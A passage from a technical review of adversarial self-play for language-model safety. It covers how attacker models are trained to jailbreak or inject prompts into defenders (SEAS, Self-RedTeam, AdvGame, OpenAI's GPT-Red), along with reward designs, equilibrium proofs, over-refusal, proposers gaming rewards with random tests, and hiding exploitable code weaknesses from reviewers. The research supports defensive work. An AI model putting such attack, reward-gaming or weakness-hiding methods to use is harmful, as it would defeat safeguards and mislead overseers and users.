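The attacker's skills transferred to models it had not trained against. Without further training, the version that had finished on Terra succeeded within ten attempts in 47.3 per cent of cases on the newer GPT-6-Luna. On five other models, its success rate ranged from 21.8 to 95.4 per cent, while the untrained attacker almost never succeeded on any of the six. Yin and colleagues then trained it further against one of them, Meta's Muse Spark 1.2, which raised its success rate on that model from 35.5 to 82.3 per cent. It also succeeded in 73.9 per cent of cases on the next version, Muse Spark 1.3, without having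 trained against it, although Meta had reported that this version was better at resisting prompt injections.

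## Training the attacker and the defender together

Most of the attackers in the last section trained against fixed targets, and developers usually repair a model by training it on a fixed collection of attacks. Each model then tends to overfit, the attacker to the quirks of one target and the defender to one set of attacks. This is why Samvelyan and colleagues' repaired model resisted nearly all the held-out attacks but was still vulnerable to a new search for attacks. Several groups have therefore trained the attacker and the defender together, so that each keeps facing an opponent it has not yet adapted to.

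### Training in rounds

In *SEAS*, Diao, Li and colleagues (2024) alternated between attacking and training. They started with two copies of Llama 3 8B and trained one to write attacks and the other, the defender, to follow ordinary instructions. They gave the defender no safety training at this stage. In each round, the attacker wrote five attacks from each of 5,000 seed prompts. The defender replied to every attack five times, and a safety classifier labelled the 125,000 replies.

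Both models then learned from pairs of outputs. Each of the attacker's pairs contained a successful attack and a failed one, and each of the defender's contained a safe reply and an unsafe reply to the same attack. Training made the better output in each pair more likely and the worse one less likely.

After three rounds, Diao and colleagues tested every version of the attacker against every version of the defender. The table gives the success rate per attempt.

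| Attacker | Original defender | After round 1 | After round 2 | After round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 54.9% | 16.4% | 6.3% | 3.1% |
| After round 1 | 88.2% | 59.0% | 14.6% | 7.1% |
| After round 2 | 91.3% | 90.6% | 51.5% | 24.9% |
| After round 3 | 95.2% | 97.1% | 92.9% | 74.0% |

The final defender resisted the original attacker almost completely, but the final attacker still usually beat it. When both models came from the same round, the attacker's success rate went from 55 to 59, 51 and then 74 per cent, so it succeeded more than half the time in every round. The defender did much better on a fixed test set that Diao and colleagues built, where its failure rate fell from 62.2 to 7.0 per cent, lower than GPT-4's 15.5 per cent.

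The defender sometimes wins. When Diao and colleagues repeated the experiment with a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model in both roles, the final attacker succeeded against the final defender in only 1.1 per cent of attempts.

Training in rounds helped. Diao and colleagues also trained the original Llama defender once on the data from all three rounds, and it failed on 26.8 per cent of the test set, compared with 7.0 per cent for the defender trained round by round.

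### One model in both roles

Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, update the attacker and the defender after every batch of exchanges, without waiting for the end of a round. Their system, Self-RedTeam, uses a single network for both roles. Each exchange has four steps:

1. The model receives a seed request and an instruction to act as the attacker. Half of the seeds are harmful and half are harmless.
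2. It rewrites the request. A harmful request should become harder to recognise but keep its purpose, while a harmless one should look suspicious but stay harmless.
3. The same model, now in the defender's role, replies to the rewritten request.
4. A judge called WildGuard labels whether the request was harmful, whether the reply was harmful, and whether the reply was a refusal.

The model reasons before it writes in both roles, and neither role has access to the other's reasoning. The defender also receives half of the seeds in their original wording, so that it keeps its ability to handle plain requests.

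The harmless seeds are there to prevent over-refusal. If the defender saw only harmful requests, it could win every time by refusing. When some requests are harmless, the attacker can also win by tricking the defender into refusing one of them.

The judge's labels determine the defender's reward. In the table, h is the number of points at stake for the reply's harmfulness, and f is the number at stake for refusing or answering correctly. The attacker's reward is the defender's with the sign reversed.

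| Request | Reply | Defender's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Refusal | h + f |
| Harmful | Safe reply that is not a refusal | h − f |
| Harmful | Harmful answer | −h − f |
| Harmless | Safe answer | h + f |
| Harmless | Refusal | h − f |
| Harmless | Harmful answer | −h + f |

Two smaller rewards are not part of this zero-sum game. Both roles earn one for keeping their reasoning separate from their output, and the attacker earns the other if its rewritten request matches the seed request in being harmful or harmless.

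Liu and colleagues train one network as both attacker and defender, with opposite rewards for the two roles. They therefore judge whether an output did better than expected by comparing it only with others from the same role, a step they found critical. Because the game alone made the model worse at conversation, they also mix in ordinary training on harmless requests, using answers written by the original model.

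### What self-play changed

Liu and colleagues compared Self-RedTeam's self-play with training an attacker against a fixed defender. Self-play produced attacks that were 17.8 per cent more varied, by a measure that compares their meanings. The researchers also had GPT-4o sort about 250 late attacks from each method into a published list of 35 tactics. The attacker trained against a fixed defender used one tactic in 86 per cent of its attacks, even though its seed requests covered many subjects. Under self-play, no tactic accounted for more than 30 per cent of attacks.

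Other researchers have not always found this benefit. In *Learning to Attack and Defend*, Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026) alternated between updating separate attacker and defender models, but the attacks still became less varied as training went on. Two recent techniques for preserving variety did not solve the problem. Bullwinkel and Kim's team used a different training algorithm from Liu and colleagues, so updating the defender during training may help only under some training methods.

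A natural baseline for the defender is a model trained only to defend, on a fixed set of prompts. The table shows results for a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters. The attack columns give the share of fixed attack prompts that drew a harmful reply. The quality column gives the win rate against GPT-4o on AlpacaEval 2, where a judge compares the two models' answers to everyday requests.

| Training | WildJailbreak attacks | HarmBench attacks | Harmless requests answered | Quality |
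|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 74.2% | 13.1% | 99.2% | 36.9% |
| Defender only | 51.4% | 8.3% | 98.3% | 22.5% |
| Self-play | 27.2% | 4.6% | 95.5% | 21.0% |
| Defender only, with ordinary examples | 50.5% | 8.4% | 98.8% | 35.5% |
| Self-play, with ordinary examples | 37.2% | 6.4% | 96.9% | 38.1% |

The defender-only model quickly learned to give harmless replies to nearly all of its training prompts, but half of the WildJailbreak attacks still worked on it. Self-play did better on both sets of attacks. Adding the ordinary examples restored the quality of the model's answers but lost some of the gain in safety. The model still followed fewer of the prompts with precisely checkable instructions, 74 per cent, down from 80 per cent. Its score on a broad test of knowledge did not change.

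The advantage of self-play was smaller for other models. When both training methods included ordinary examples, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model failed on 48.9 per cent of WildJailbreak attacks after self-play and 56.6 per cent after defender-only training. On HarmBench, it failed on about 16 per cent after either method. The seed requests came from WildJailbreak, which may have helped self-play on that benchmark. Self-play also trained on 50 per cent more samples, because it added the attacker's prompts to the fixed set, so part of its advantage could come from more training.

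Liu and colleagues report that their method improved safety by up to 95 per cent. The largest reductions in failure rate were on plain harmful requests, which the original models already refused most of the time. On one set of these requests, Llama 3.1 8B's failure rate fell from 6.3 to 0.3 per cent. On the disguised requests in WildJailbreak, its rate fell from 67.5 to 21.4 per cent, a smaller relative reduction that prevents many more failures.

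The trained models also did better against attackers that adapt to them. PAIR's success rate against the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model fell from 21.8 to 10.8 per cent. An attacker that spreads its request over several turns still succeeded 66 per cent of the time, down from 76 per cent. Self-RedTeam's own attacker has just one turn, so the defender had no practice with longer conversations.

### A proof that the defender ends up safe

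Liu and colleagues prove that a defender would be safe if training reached an equilibrium. In their simplified game, an unsafe reply scores −1 and a safe reply scores between 0 and 1. The attacker tries to lower the average score and the defender tries to raise it:

min over π_A of ( max over π_D of E[ r(y_A, y_D) ] ).

Here π_A and π_D are the policies of the attacker and the defender, y_A is the attacker's prompt, y_D is the defender's reply, and r is the judge's score. The theorem is that if the two policies form a Nash equilibrium, the defender gives a safe reply to every possible prompt. The proof is short:

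1. Suppose the defender at equilibrium gives an unsafe reply to some prompt.
2. An attacker that always sent this prompt would bring the average score down to −1. The equilibrium attacker must do at least as well, so the average score at equilibrium is −1.
3. A defender that refused every request would score at least 0 against the same attacker.
4. The defender could therefore do better by changing its policy, which is impossible at an equilibrium.

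Self-RedTeam's guarantee follows similar logic to PAIRED's. The defender can always bring the score to zero by refusing, just as PAIRED's solver can always bring regret to zero by copying the antagonist. Natasha Jaques co-authored both papers.

The proof requires every refusal to score at least 0 and every unsafe reply to score less than 0. In the reward table, both conditions hold only if h is greater than f, which the designers can ensure by giving harmfulness more weight than refusal. If h and f are equal, a harmful answer to a harmless request scores 0, the same as a refusal, and the proof no longer rules it out.

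They have less control over the judge. "Safe" in the theorem means that the judge scores the reply as safe, so even at equilibrium the defender could give harmful replies that the judge fails to recognise. Liu and colleagues checked whether the model had merely learned to get good scores from WildGuard, the judge used in training. The model also improved on tests scored by other judges, and training with a different judge worked slightly better still. The gains are therefore probably real, but the theorem guarantees harmless replies only if the judge is right about every reply.

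The second step of the proof assumes that the attacker can send any prompt. In practice, the attacker is a language model that rewrites seed requests, and training penalizes it for drifting from its original way of writing. This makes it very unlikely to produce the meaningless strings of characters that some other methods use as attacks. The defender could remain vulnerable to these strings without the attacker ever exposing the weakness.

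The theorem also does not show that training reaches an equilibrium. By the end of training, the defender gave harmless replies to almost all of its own attacker's prompts, but the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model still failed on 37 per cent of WildJailbreak attacks. At the theorem's equilibrium, with an accurate judge, it would not fail on any of them.

The proof also assumes that the defender always gives the same reply to the same prompt, whereas language models usually choose their words partly at random. Wen, He and colleagues (2026) point out in *MAGIC* that Liu and colleagues' result guarantees safety only on average. For example, a defender that gives an unsafe reply to a prompt one time in ten, and a perfect reply otherwise, has an average score of 0.8 on that prompt. If the attacker can already hold the average score below 0.8 with other prompts, it gains nothing by using this one,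 so the defender gets no reward for fixing the fault.

Wen and colleagues avoid this problem by using a stricter equilibrium, called subgame perfect, in which the defender gives its best possible reply to every prompt, including those the attacker never sends. If every prompt has some safe reply, every reply this defender might give is safe. This guarantee is stronger, but it assumes much of what a developer wants to achieve. They acknowledge that computing such an equilibrium exactly is generally infeasible for language models, so they approximate it by training the attacker and defender in turn.

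### What the extra rewards do to the guarantee

The rewards for format and for keeping to the seed's purpose are not zero-sum, since a point that the attacker earns for format does not lower the defender's reward. Liu and colleagues therefore treat these rewards as rules about which policies are allowed. Both players' policies must keep to the format. The attacker's must also still be able to produce harmless requests, and the defender's must not refuse harmless requests. Within these limits, the game is zero-sum again. The extra rewards act as penalties for breaking the rules, and the larger they are, the closer the real game comes to the restricted one.

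Liu and colleagues say that the theorem then applies unchanged, but the original proof uses two policies that the rules forbid: a defender that refuses everything, including harmless requests, and an attacker that sends the same prompt whatever its seed. The proof still works if it instead uses a defender that changes only its unsafe replies to safe ones that the rules allow, and an attacker that changes only how it rewrites one seed. However, the guarantee then covers only prompts that the attacker could produce by rewriting some seed within the rules, which are far fewer than all possible prompts.

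### A game that is not zero-sum

*Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) gives the attacker and defender goals that are not exactly opposite. If the attacker's reward were the negative of the defender's, the attacker could win by making the defender write gibberish, which is neither a helpful answer nor a good refusal. The attacker's task would then be too easy, and the defender would not learn to resist realistic attacks.

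Their system, AdvGame, instead swaps the attacker's and defender's goals depending on whether a request is harmful or harmless. On a harmful request, the defender tries to deflect by offering safe information on a related subject, and the attacker tries to get a helpful answer. On a harmless request, the defender tries to help and the attacker tries to make it deflect. The attacker therefore does best by making the defender mistake one kind of request for the other, and gains nothing from gibberish.

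AdvGame trains the attacker and the defender as two separate networks and updates both at every step. The attacker rewrites each seed request in two ways, and the defender gives two replies to each version. A judge then picks the better of two outputs, because language models are better at comparing answers than at scoring them consistently. Paulus and colleagues also generate the prompts and replies with a running average of each model's recent versions, which changes more smoothly than the latest version.

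The table compares AdvGame with Self-RedTeam, an early version of which appeared in 2025. Both started from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. The first two rows give results against fixed attacks, and the next two give results against attacks that adapt to the model under test. The figures differ from those reported by Liu and colleagues partly because Paulus and colleagues used a different judge.

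| Test | Original model | Self-RedTeam | AdvGame |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench attacks that succeed | 31.6% | 16.8% | 4.7% |
| WildJailbreak attacks that succeed | 69.6% | 41.1% | 8.5% |
| Harmful goals that PAIR achieves | 45.0% | 37.2% | 7.2% |
| Harmful goals that GCG achieves | 61.6% | 23.4% | 25.3% |
| Harmless WildJailbreak requests answered | 100% | 98.4% | 94.4% |

AdvGame's defender was much more robust to readable attacks, although it refused a few more harmless requests. It had no advantage against GCG, which searches for strings of characters that need not make sense. Paulus and colleagues had deliberately trained it only on attacks in natural language. With a Llama model, the defender refused many more harmless requests, and the share it answered on WildJailbreak fell from 98.8 to 69.9 per cent. The same model trained with Self-RedTeam answered 72.8 per cent.

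Paulus and colleagues also changed parts of AdvGame one at a time. When they trained the attacker only to use the right format, and not to attack better, the attack success rate on WildJailbreak rose from 8.5 to 16.6 per cent, so an improving attacker had helped. The details of scoring and training mattered more in this system. The rate rose to 30.8 per cent when the judge scored replies one by one, and to 49.5 per cent when the latest models generated the data instead of the averaged ones.

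### GPT-Red's training loop

OpenAI trained GPT-Red by self-play on a far larger scale. It started from GPT-5.5, its best model at the time, and used about as much computing power as it had spent on the reinforcement learning of its recent production models. OpenAI describes a loop of seven steps:

1. Choose a scenario, consisting of a conversation, a set of files and one of the defenders.
2. Choose where the attack will go, usually in the output of a tool, and give the attacker a goal that suits the scenario. The attacker also receives some of what a real adversary might know, such as the user's latest message.
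3. Let the attacker try out attacks on the defender and submit a final version. The trial runs are then thrown away.
4. Check that the attack is valid, and give the attacker no reward if it is not.
5. Put the attack in the chosen place and let the defender continue its work from there.
6. Check whether the attack achieved its goal and whether the defender completed its original task, and reward each model accordingly.
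7. Update the attacker and the defender by reinforcement learning.

OpenAI used an attacker with no special training to test how much the trial runs in the third step help. The attacker succeeded in more cases when it could revise its attack after each query than when it made the same number of independent attempts, and the advantage grew with the number of queries.

The sixth step usually keeps the game from being fully zero-sum. If the defender ignores an injection but fails to finish its task, neither side succeeds. The rewards are closer to exact opposites for jailbreaks, where a rubric measures how close the defender's reply comes to the most harmful possible answer. The attacker tries to raise this score and the defender tries to lower it.

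### Turning ordinary tasks into attack scenarios

Self-RedTeam and AdvGame start from lists of requests. Training an assistant that uses tools requires more elaborate scenarios, with web pages, files and a job to do. OpenAI creates these scenarios by converting tasks it already uses to train its models' ordinary abilities. For example, while a defender works on a research question, the training system can pause it just after a web search and let the attacker edit one of the results. The defender then continues without being told about the edit.

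The same method works for emails, calendar entries, files in a software project and the output of almost any other tool. The attacker can change only one tool response or a set of unprivileged files, and only material that an outsider could plausibly have written. OpenAI also built scenarios where the attack is an image, such as a scanned document or an advertisement on a web page. If the attacker replaces an image that the defender needs, the new image must contain the same facts so that the defender can still complete the original task.

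More ordinary training tasks therefore mean more attack scenarios. The defenders also learn to resist attacks while doing the kind of work users will give them. GPT-Red trained on some ordinary tasks without attacks too, to stay good at following instructions and using a computer.

### A population of defenders

In early experiments, OpenAI trained the attacker against one defender, and the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks even though the defender was learning too. Bullwinkel and colleagues found the same collapse. To fix this, OpenAI trained the attacker against many defenders that were robust to different kinds of attack. An attacker that faces many defenders does better by first exploring each one's weaknesses than by always using the same attack.

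To test this, OpenAI trained an early version of GPT-Red against nine fixed defenders. It then took the attacks that had worked on one defender and tried them on the other eight. Many failed, which suggests that the attacker had adapted its approach to each defender.

OpenAI studied how training progressed in smaller experiments, in which the attacker had to make the defender break an instruction from a higher authority, such as the developer. The attack success rate repeatedly rose when the attacker discovered a new strategy and fell when the defender learned to resist it. Simple attacks appeared early in training and more complex ones later.

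Such a cycle could mean that neither model was making lasting progress, with the attacker forgetting old strategies as it learned new ones. OpenAI checked for this by testing attackers from different stages of training against defenders from different stages, as Diao and colleagues had done. Later attackers were better against almost all the defenders, including the early ones. Attackers that OpenAI trained against a fixed defender became good at beating it, but they did worse against others and were more likely to keep using the same strategy.

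Another experiment measured how well defenders resisted direct prompt injections that they had not trained on. OpenAI trained defenders against three kinds of attacker:

- a language model that received instructions to attack but no training,
- the same kind of model with the ability to query the defender and revise its attacks, and
- an attacker that learned by self-play.

The defenders that trained against the self-play attacker improved fastest and ended up the most robust. This shows that a defender learns more from a trained attacker than from an untrained one. OpenAI did not include an attacker that was trained first and then kept fixed, so the results don't show how much the defender gains from an attacker that keeps changing. AdvGame's comparison has the same gap, since its fixed attacker had never learned to attack well.

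The missing comparison matters because OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 on attacks from the finished GPT-Red. GPT-5.6 was not one of the defenders in the self-play loop that helped make GPT-Red a strong attacker. OpenAI plans to repeat the cycle, using each new production model as a harder opponent for the next attacker. Across generations, this process resembles the rounds in SEAS.

### One network or two

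*ACEA*, a 2026 paper on contests between attackers and defenders, notes that researchers are split on whether one model should play both roles. It lists Self-RedTeam among the systems that use one model for both and MAGIC among those that separate the roles.

Liu and colleagues used one network as both attacker and defender, partly to save memory so that researchers with modest computers could use the method. They also wanted to see whether a model could find and correct its own blind spots with little outside help. An external attacker might have different blind spots, and the defender could overfit to that attacker's style.

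The most important objection for a deployed model is that a network trained to attack can still attack after training ends. Paulus and colleagues argue that a model is unsafe as a defender if it writes harmful attacks when given the right prompt. For the same reason, OpenAI keeps GPT-Red separate from the models it releases.

Liu and colleagues accept that their models need extra safeguards. They suggest telling the model to refuse prompts that resemble the attacker's instructions, monitoring its inputs and outputs with a safety classifier, and restricting who can download it. They acknowledge that instructions alone cannot stop a sophisticated user. Restricting downloads may be reasonable for a research model, but a company that offers its defender to the public would also be offering the attacker.

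A shared network can also make training harder. Wen and colleagues argue that the two roles pull the network's internal numbers in opposite directions. Liu and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B refused to write an attack in 25 per cent of cases, apparently because its safety training carried over into the attacker's role. The Qwen models refused in at most about 0.1 per cent of cases. An attacker with its own network may also refuse if it starts from a safety-trained model. Wen and colleagues therefore first trained their attacker on examples of 20 rewriting strategies.

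It is hard to tell how much separate networks improve the defender. The closest comparison is a version of AdvGame that uses numerical scores and a training algorithm similar to Self-RedTeam's, but keeps the separate networks and the swapped goals. With the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, 14.9 per cent of HarmBench attacks succeeded against this version, 16.8 per cent against Self-RedTeam and 4.7 per cent against the full AdvGame. On WildJailbreak, the figures were 22.3, 41.1 and 8.5 per cent. Separating the networks may have helped, but on HarmBench most of AdvGame's advantage came from its other features. The strongest reason to use two networks is therefore to avoid releasing a trained attacker.

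Developers who train a proposer and a solver rarely have this worry. A model that can write good mathematics problems is no more dangerous to release than one that can solve them, and the two skills support each other. Paulus and colleagues say that a shared network may make sense when a teacher sets problems for a student, because both roles have the same aim. Wei and colleagues' bug-fixing system is less clear-cut, because hiding bugs from a project's tests is a skill a developer might prefer not to release.

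## Whether an attack is the same thing as a hard training task

A doctored web page that fools an assistant has a lot in common with a planted bug that defeats a solver. The case for treating attacks and hard training tasks as the same thing has four premises:

1. Both methods search for inputs that the current model handles badly.
2. The model could have handled those inputs well.
3. Training on the inputs teaches the model to handle them.
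4. If the search and the training reach an equilibrium, no exploitable weakness remains.

No single paper presents the argument this way, so this version is a reconstruction. The derivations and worked examples below are original unless a source is cited.

### Rewards that differ at a single point

*Survive or Collapse* (2026), which analyses self-play between a proposer and a solver, describes the proposer as maximising the difficulty of its tasks for the current solver. This description also fits an attacker, but the reward formulas differ slightly. In the table, s is the share of attempts at one input that succeed. A defender's attempt succeeds if it resists the attack, so an attacker that earns 1 for each harmful reply earns 1 − s on average. *DARC* (2026) uses the midpoint reward, −|s − ½|, to express the preference of systems like R-Zero for tasks that the solver gets right half the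 time. The last column is learnability, s(1 − s).

| s | Absolute Zero | Self-play SWE-RL | Midpoint reward | Attacker | Learnability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.8 | −0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| 1/8 | 0.875 | 0.775 | −0.375 | 0.875 | 0.109 |
| 1/2 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 7/8 | 0.125 | −0.575 | −0.375 | 0.125 | 0.109 |
| 1 | 0 | −0.8 | −0.5 | 0 | 0 |

The columns for Absolute Zero and the attacker differ only in the top row, where the other model always fails. In that case the attacker gets its highest reward and Absolute Zero's proposer gets none.

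This exception changes which inputs are worth looking for. Suppose a generator can choose between an input that the other model handles 26 per cent of the time and one that it handles 5 per cent of the time. The attacker's expected reward is 0.74 for the first and 0.95 for the second, so the harder input is the better choice. For Absolute Zero's proposer, which measures s from eight attempts, the expected reward is 0.65 for the first and only 0.29 for the second, because all eight attempts at the harder input will probably fail.

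However, the disagreement shrinks as the number of attempts grows. With G attempts per task, the proposer's expected reward is highest when each attempt succeeds with probability

p = 1 − G^(−1/(G−1)).

This is 0.26 for 8 attempts, 0.06 for 64 and 0.007 for 1,000. With enough attempts, a proposer would therefore look for almost the same inputs as an attacker. It would still reject an input that the solver never gets right, because the task may be impossible or the solver may be unable to learn from it. The same two possibilities apply to an attack that always works.

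### When the lowest score is also the largest regret

Regret rules out impossible tasks. In shorter notation, the regret on an input x is V*(x) − V(x), where V(x) is the model's expected score and V*(x) is the best achievable one. Now suppose that V*(x) is the same number, c, for every input. Regret is then c − V(x), so the input with the lowest score is also the input with the largest regret. The same holds for the model's side of the game, since

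min over π of ( max over x of Regret ) = c − max over π of ( min over x of V ).

When the best achievable score is the same on every task, the policy that minimises the largest regret also maximises the worst score. Dennis and colleagues could treat minimax regret and maximin as rival rules because the best achievable score varies from maze to maze.

If the judge scores only harm, with −1 for a harmful reply and 0 for any other, the best achievable score is 0 on every prompt, because the defender can always refuse. Regret on a prompt is then the probability of a harmful reply, which is the attack success rate per attempt. An attacker that maximises its success rate therefore also maximises regret, and it doesn't need an antagonist like PAIRED's to show that a good response exists. Mazes have no equivalent of refusal, which is why a proposer that minimised the solver's score could make a maze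 unsolvable by walling off the goal.

The equality no longer holds when helpfulness is scored. Suppose a helpful answer to a harmless request scores 1, a refusal scores 0, and a harmful answer scores −1. The table shows a defender that refuses everything.

| Request | Best possible score | Defender's score | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Harmless | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Harmless but impossible to fulfil | 0 | 0 | 0 |

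An attacker that minimises the score does equally well with every row. Only regret singles out the harmless request that the defender should have answered. If the defender improved and began to answer ordinary requests, the score-minimising attacker would switch to impossible ones, as the proposer in Language Self-Play did.

Some researchers search directly for over-refusal. *EVOREFUSE* (2025) uses an evolutionary algorithm to find harmless requests that a model is likely to refuse because they look malicious. Training on the results reduced over-refusals by about 30 per cent without making the model less safe. Other systems rely on a fixed supply of harmless requests. In the training method of Bullwinkel and colleagues, the defender is rewarded for answering such requests helpfully, which stops it from refusing everything. The attacker works only on harmful goals, so it never searches for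 new cases of over-refusal.

Self-RedTeam, the system of Liu and colleagues, restores the equality through its choice of rewards. The defender can earn at most h + f on any request, which it gets for refusing a harmful request or safely answering a harmless one. Because this maximum is the same for both kinds of request, an attacker that minimises the defender's reward also maximises the defender's regret. A defender that refuses everything has a regret of 2f on every harmless request, and the attacker can find this failure. The equality holds because the judge checks only whether the defender answered. If the judge also graded the quality of the answer, some questions would allow better answers than others, and the best achievable reward would vary again.

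The premise that the model could have avoided the failure holds for attacks on safety, and researchers can extend it to over-refusal by designing the rewards carefully. It does not necessarily hold for every input that a model handles badly.

### An attack that always works

To a developer who is measuring a model, an attack that succeeds every time is the best possible finding. It can also be worthless for training. As with tasks that a solver never gets right, the usual algorithms learn nothing when every attempt fails, because they reinforce each attempt according to its advantage,

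Aᵢ = (rᵢ − μ) / (σ + ε),

where rᵢ is the reward for attempt i, μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. If the defender gives a harmful reply all eight times, every advantage is zero.

*Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) points out that this problem is hard to notice because the usual loss and accuracy curves look stable while it happens. *Spend Your Rollouts Where It Counts* (2026) shows that the update is largest when half the attempts succeed. As successes become rarer, the signal falls slowly at first, then drops to zero. With eight attempts, the positive advantages add up to 4 if the defender resists four times, 2.6 if it resists once, and 0 if it never does, so a single refusal preserves about two thirds of the maximum signal.

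This problem comes from how the algorithm compares attempts, and doesn't refute the premise that training on a failure removes it. Liu and colleagues compare the score of each of the defender's replies with the average score of its replies to other prompts in the batch. A harmful reply to an attack that always works still scores below that average, so training makes such replies less likely.

A developer can also supply the missing response. Samvelyan and colleagues had a model write safe refusals to successful attacks, then trained the target on them. This is much easier for attacks than for difficult tasks, because almost anyone can write a refusal, but if the solver never proves a theorem, there may be nobody who can write the proof.

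Graded rewards are a third remedy, though they have to move the model towards right answers. *DUEL* (Qiu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) trains a solver to judge whether claims about images are true. It multiplies +1 for a correct verdict, or −1 for a wrong one, by a number that is larger when the solver found its own text less probable. Attempts with the same verdict therefore receive different rewards, and the group still produces an update. But if all the verdicts are wrong, the formula gives the highest reward to the wrong answer that the solver found most probable, so the update does not lead towards the right answer.

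The best attacks for testing may differ from the best attacks for training. OpenAI ranked a set of GPT-Red's attacks by their average success over several trials, then trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and kept the stronger half for evaluation. It did this to make the test demanding, and did not compare the result with training on the stronger half. Still, a proposer that aims for a moderate solve rate would have divided the attacks similarly.

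### What an equilibrium leaves behind

The last premise is the most ambitious. It draws on Liu and colleagues' theorem that the defender is safe at equilibrium.

An attacker might always send the same harmful request, to which no reply can score above 0, while the defender refuses everything, which scores 0. This is a Nash equilibrium, because the defender cannot raise its score on that request and the attacker cannot push the score below 0 by sending anything else. The theorem holds here, since the defender is perfectly safe, but the defender is also useless. Liu and colleagues exclude this outcome with a separate rule that the defender must not refuse harmless requests. If the two sides competed over regret, the rule would be unnecessary, because the attacker would gain by switching to a harmless request.

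A game in which the attacker tries to maximize the defender's regret and the defender tries to minimize it can leave other weaknesses in place. Suppose a nurse and a would-be poisoner ask the same question about medicine doses in the same words. Answering the nurse scores 1, answering the poisoner scores −1, and refusing either scores 0. If the defender answers with probability q, its regret is 1 − q when the nurse asks and q when the poisoner does. The larger of the two is always at least 0.5, so the attacker can keep using this question and never look for weaknesses with lower regret.

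Beukman and colleagues describe the same problem, which they call regret stagnation, using T-mazes instead of a question. An attacker that maximises regret will keep asking the question even after the defender has reached q = 0.5. A different attack that works 40 per cent of the time has a regret of only 0.4, so the attacker never uses it and the defender never learns to resist it.

An attacker that minimises the score would instead always play the poisoner, and the defender's best response would be to refuse the nurse as well. Refusing is sensible if the harm is severe and the nurse can look the answer up, but it is a poor choice if most people who ask are nurses. Neither maximin nor minimax regret depends on how common each kind of sender is, so a developer who knows those frequencies should probably not rely on either rule to decide.

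Experiments have not come close enough to an equilibrium to settle the matter. *FORK* (2026) alternately trained an attacker and a guardrail, a component that protects an agent, for four updates each. It then tested every version of one against every version of the other on 65 pairs of tasks and attacks. With five attempts allowed per pair, the attack success rate averaged over all the attackers fell from 51.0 per cent against the original guardrail to 36.5 per cent after its first update and 32.7 per cent after its second. These two updates produced most of the improvement. Each new attacker gained between 1.6 and 4.7 percentage points against the guardrail it had trained on. That is only one to three pairs, so the attacker may have been close to its limit, but it was still succeeding in more than a third of cases.

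A low attack success rate at the end of training would not prove that no weakness remained. *CoDeL* (2026) trained an agent to resist prompt injections from an attacker that learned alongside it, and the attack success rate fell from 29.4 to 3.2 per cent over ten rounds. When the attacks came from a fixed set instead, the rate fell from 40.4 to 4.5 per cent within three rounds and eventually to zero, but this defender had only learned to resist the attacks in that set. The learning attacker could improve, because its success rate rose from 27.3 to 66.2 per cent when the defender stayed fixed. Reaching 3.2 per cent against such an attacker is therefore a greater achievement than reaching zero against a fixed set, although a stronger attacker might still defeat both defenders.

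### A proposer that wins whatever the solver does

The strongest argument against identity comes from an appendix in which Wei and colleagues analyse their own bug-fixing game. The solver's expected reward on a bug with solve rate s is 2s − 1. For any valid bug that the solver fixes at least once, the proposer's reward can be rewritten as

1 − 1.8s = 0.1 − 0.9(2s − 1).

The proposer therefore gains exactly when the solver loses, as in a zero-sum game. The exception is again s = 0, where the solver earns −1 and the proposer earns −0.8. Wei and colleagues put the best solve rate for the proposer at around 0.2, while the formula for eight attempts gives 0.26. They also show that for a reward of the form sᵃ(1 − s)ᵇ, the best solve rate is about a/(a + b), which is one half for learnability.

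A proposer with enough freedom can hit its target pass rate without setting a real task. If it controls the tests, it can write one that passes at random with that probability. The solver's repair then doesn't affect the result, and the proposer gets its maximum expected reward indefinitely. Banning random tests is not enough, because a test could still depend on an arbitrary property of the submitted code that behaves like a random number. If the proposer cannot change the tests, it can make the program fail at random and scramble the rest of the code so that the solver cannot find the fault.

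In game theory, a strategy is dominant if it is the best choice whatever the other side does. Wei and colleagues note that the scrambled program is not quite dominant, since the solver could still make the code worse and spoil the proposer's success rate. But the solver has no incentive to do that.

A proposer with less freedom can use what Wei and colleagues call a tunnel-vision strategy, in which it adjusts difficulty in only one way. This strategy also applies to systems such as Absolute Zero. For example, the proposer can set multiplication problems and make the numbers longer whenever the solver improves. It can also chain several moderately hard problems together and require the solver to get all of them right. If the solver gets each problem right 70 per cent of the time, a chain of four has a solve rate of 24 per cent, which is close to the ideal, but the chain teaches nothing beyond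 what the separate problems would.

Neither trick would maximize an attacker's reward. A random test that the defender fails three times in four gives the attacker a success rate of 75 per cent, and a test that the defender always fails would earn more. The attacker cannot guarantee such failures if the judge is accurate, because the defender can refuse and reduce the attacker's reward to its minimum. The attacker's game can therefore end with a safe defender and an attacker that earns nothing. In the proposer's game, the proposer can end up with full reward even though the solver has stopped learning.

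Wei and colleagues conclude that developers should not let the proposer explore its game as fully as they would let a model explore chess or Go. They recommend basing its tasks on large, varied collections of real code and keeping its behaviour close to its original instructions. The proposer can still learn to produce valid bugs and roughly judge their difficulty. On this view, a proposer is most useful if it stops short of its best strategy, whereas an attacker that stops short makes the target model look more secure than it is. This difference affects how long developers should train each model.

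### Hidden weaknesses in code

Some inputs could come from either method. Pahwa, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Peer Pressure*, train a model to hide security weaknesses in changes to real software, while other models learn to find them as code reviewers. The result looks much like one of Wei and colleagues' planted bugs. The attacker's reward is

R = F(1 − q),

where F is 1 if the change works as intended and a real exploit succeeds against it, and 0 otherwise. The number q is the average confidence that four reviewers place in the correct verdict. If all four are certain that the code is safe, q is 0 and the attacker earns its maximum of 1.

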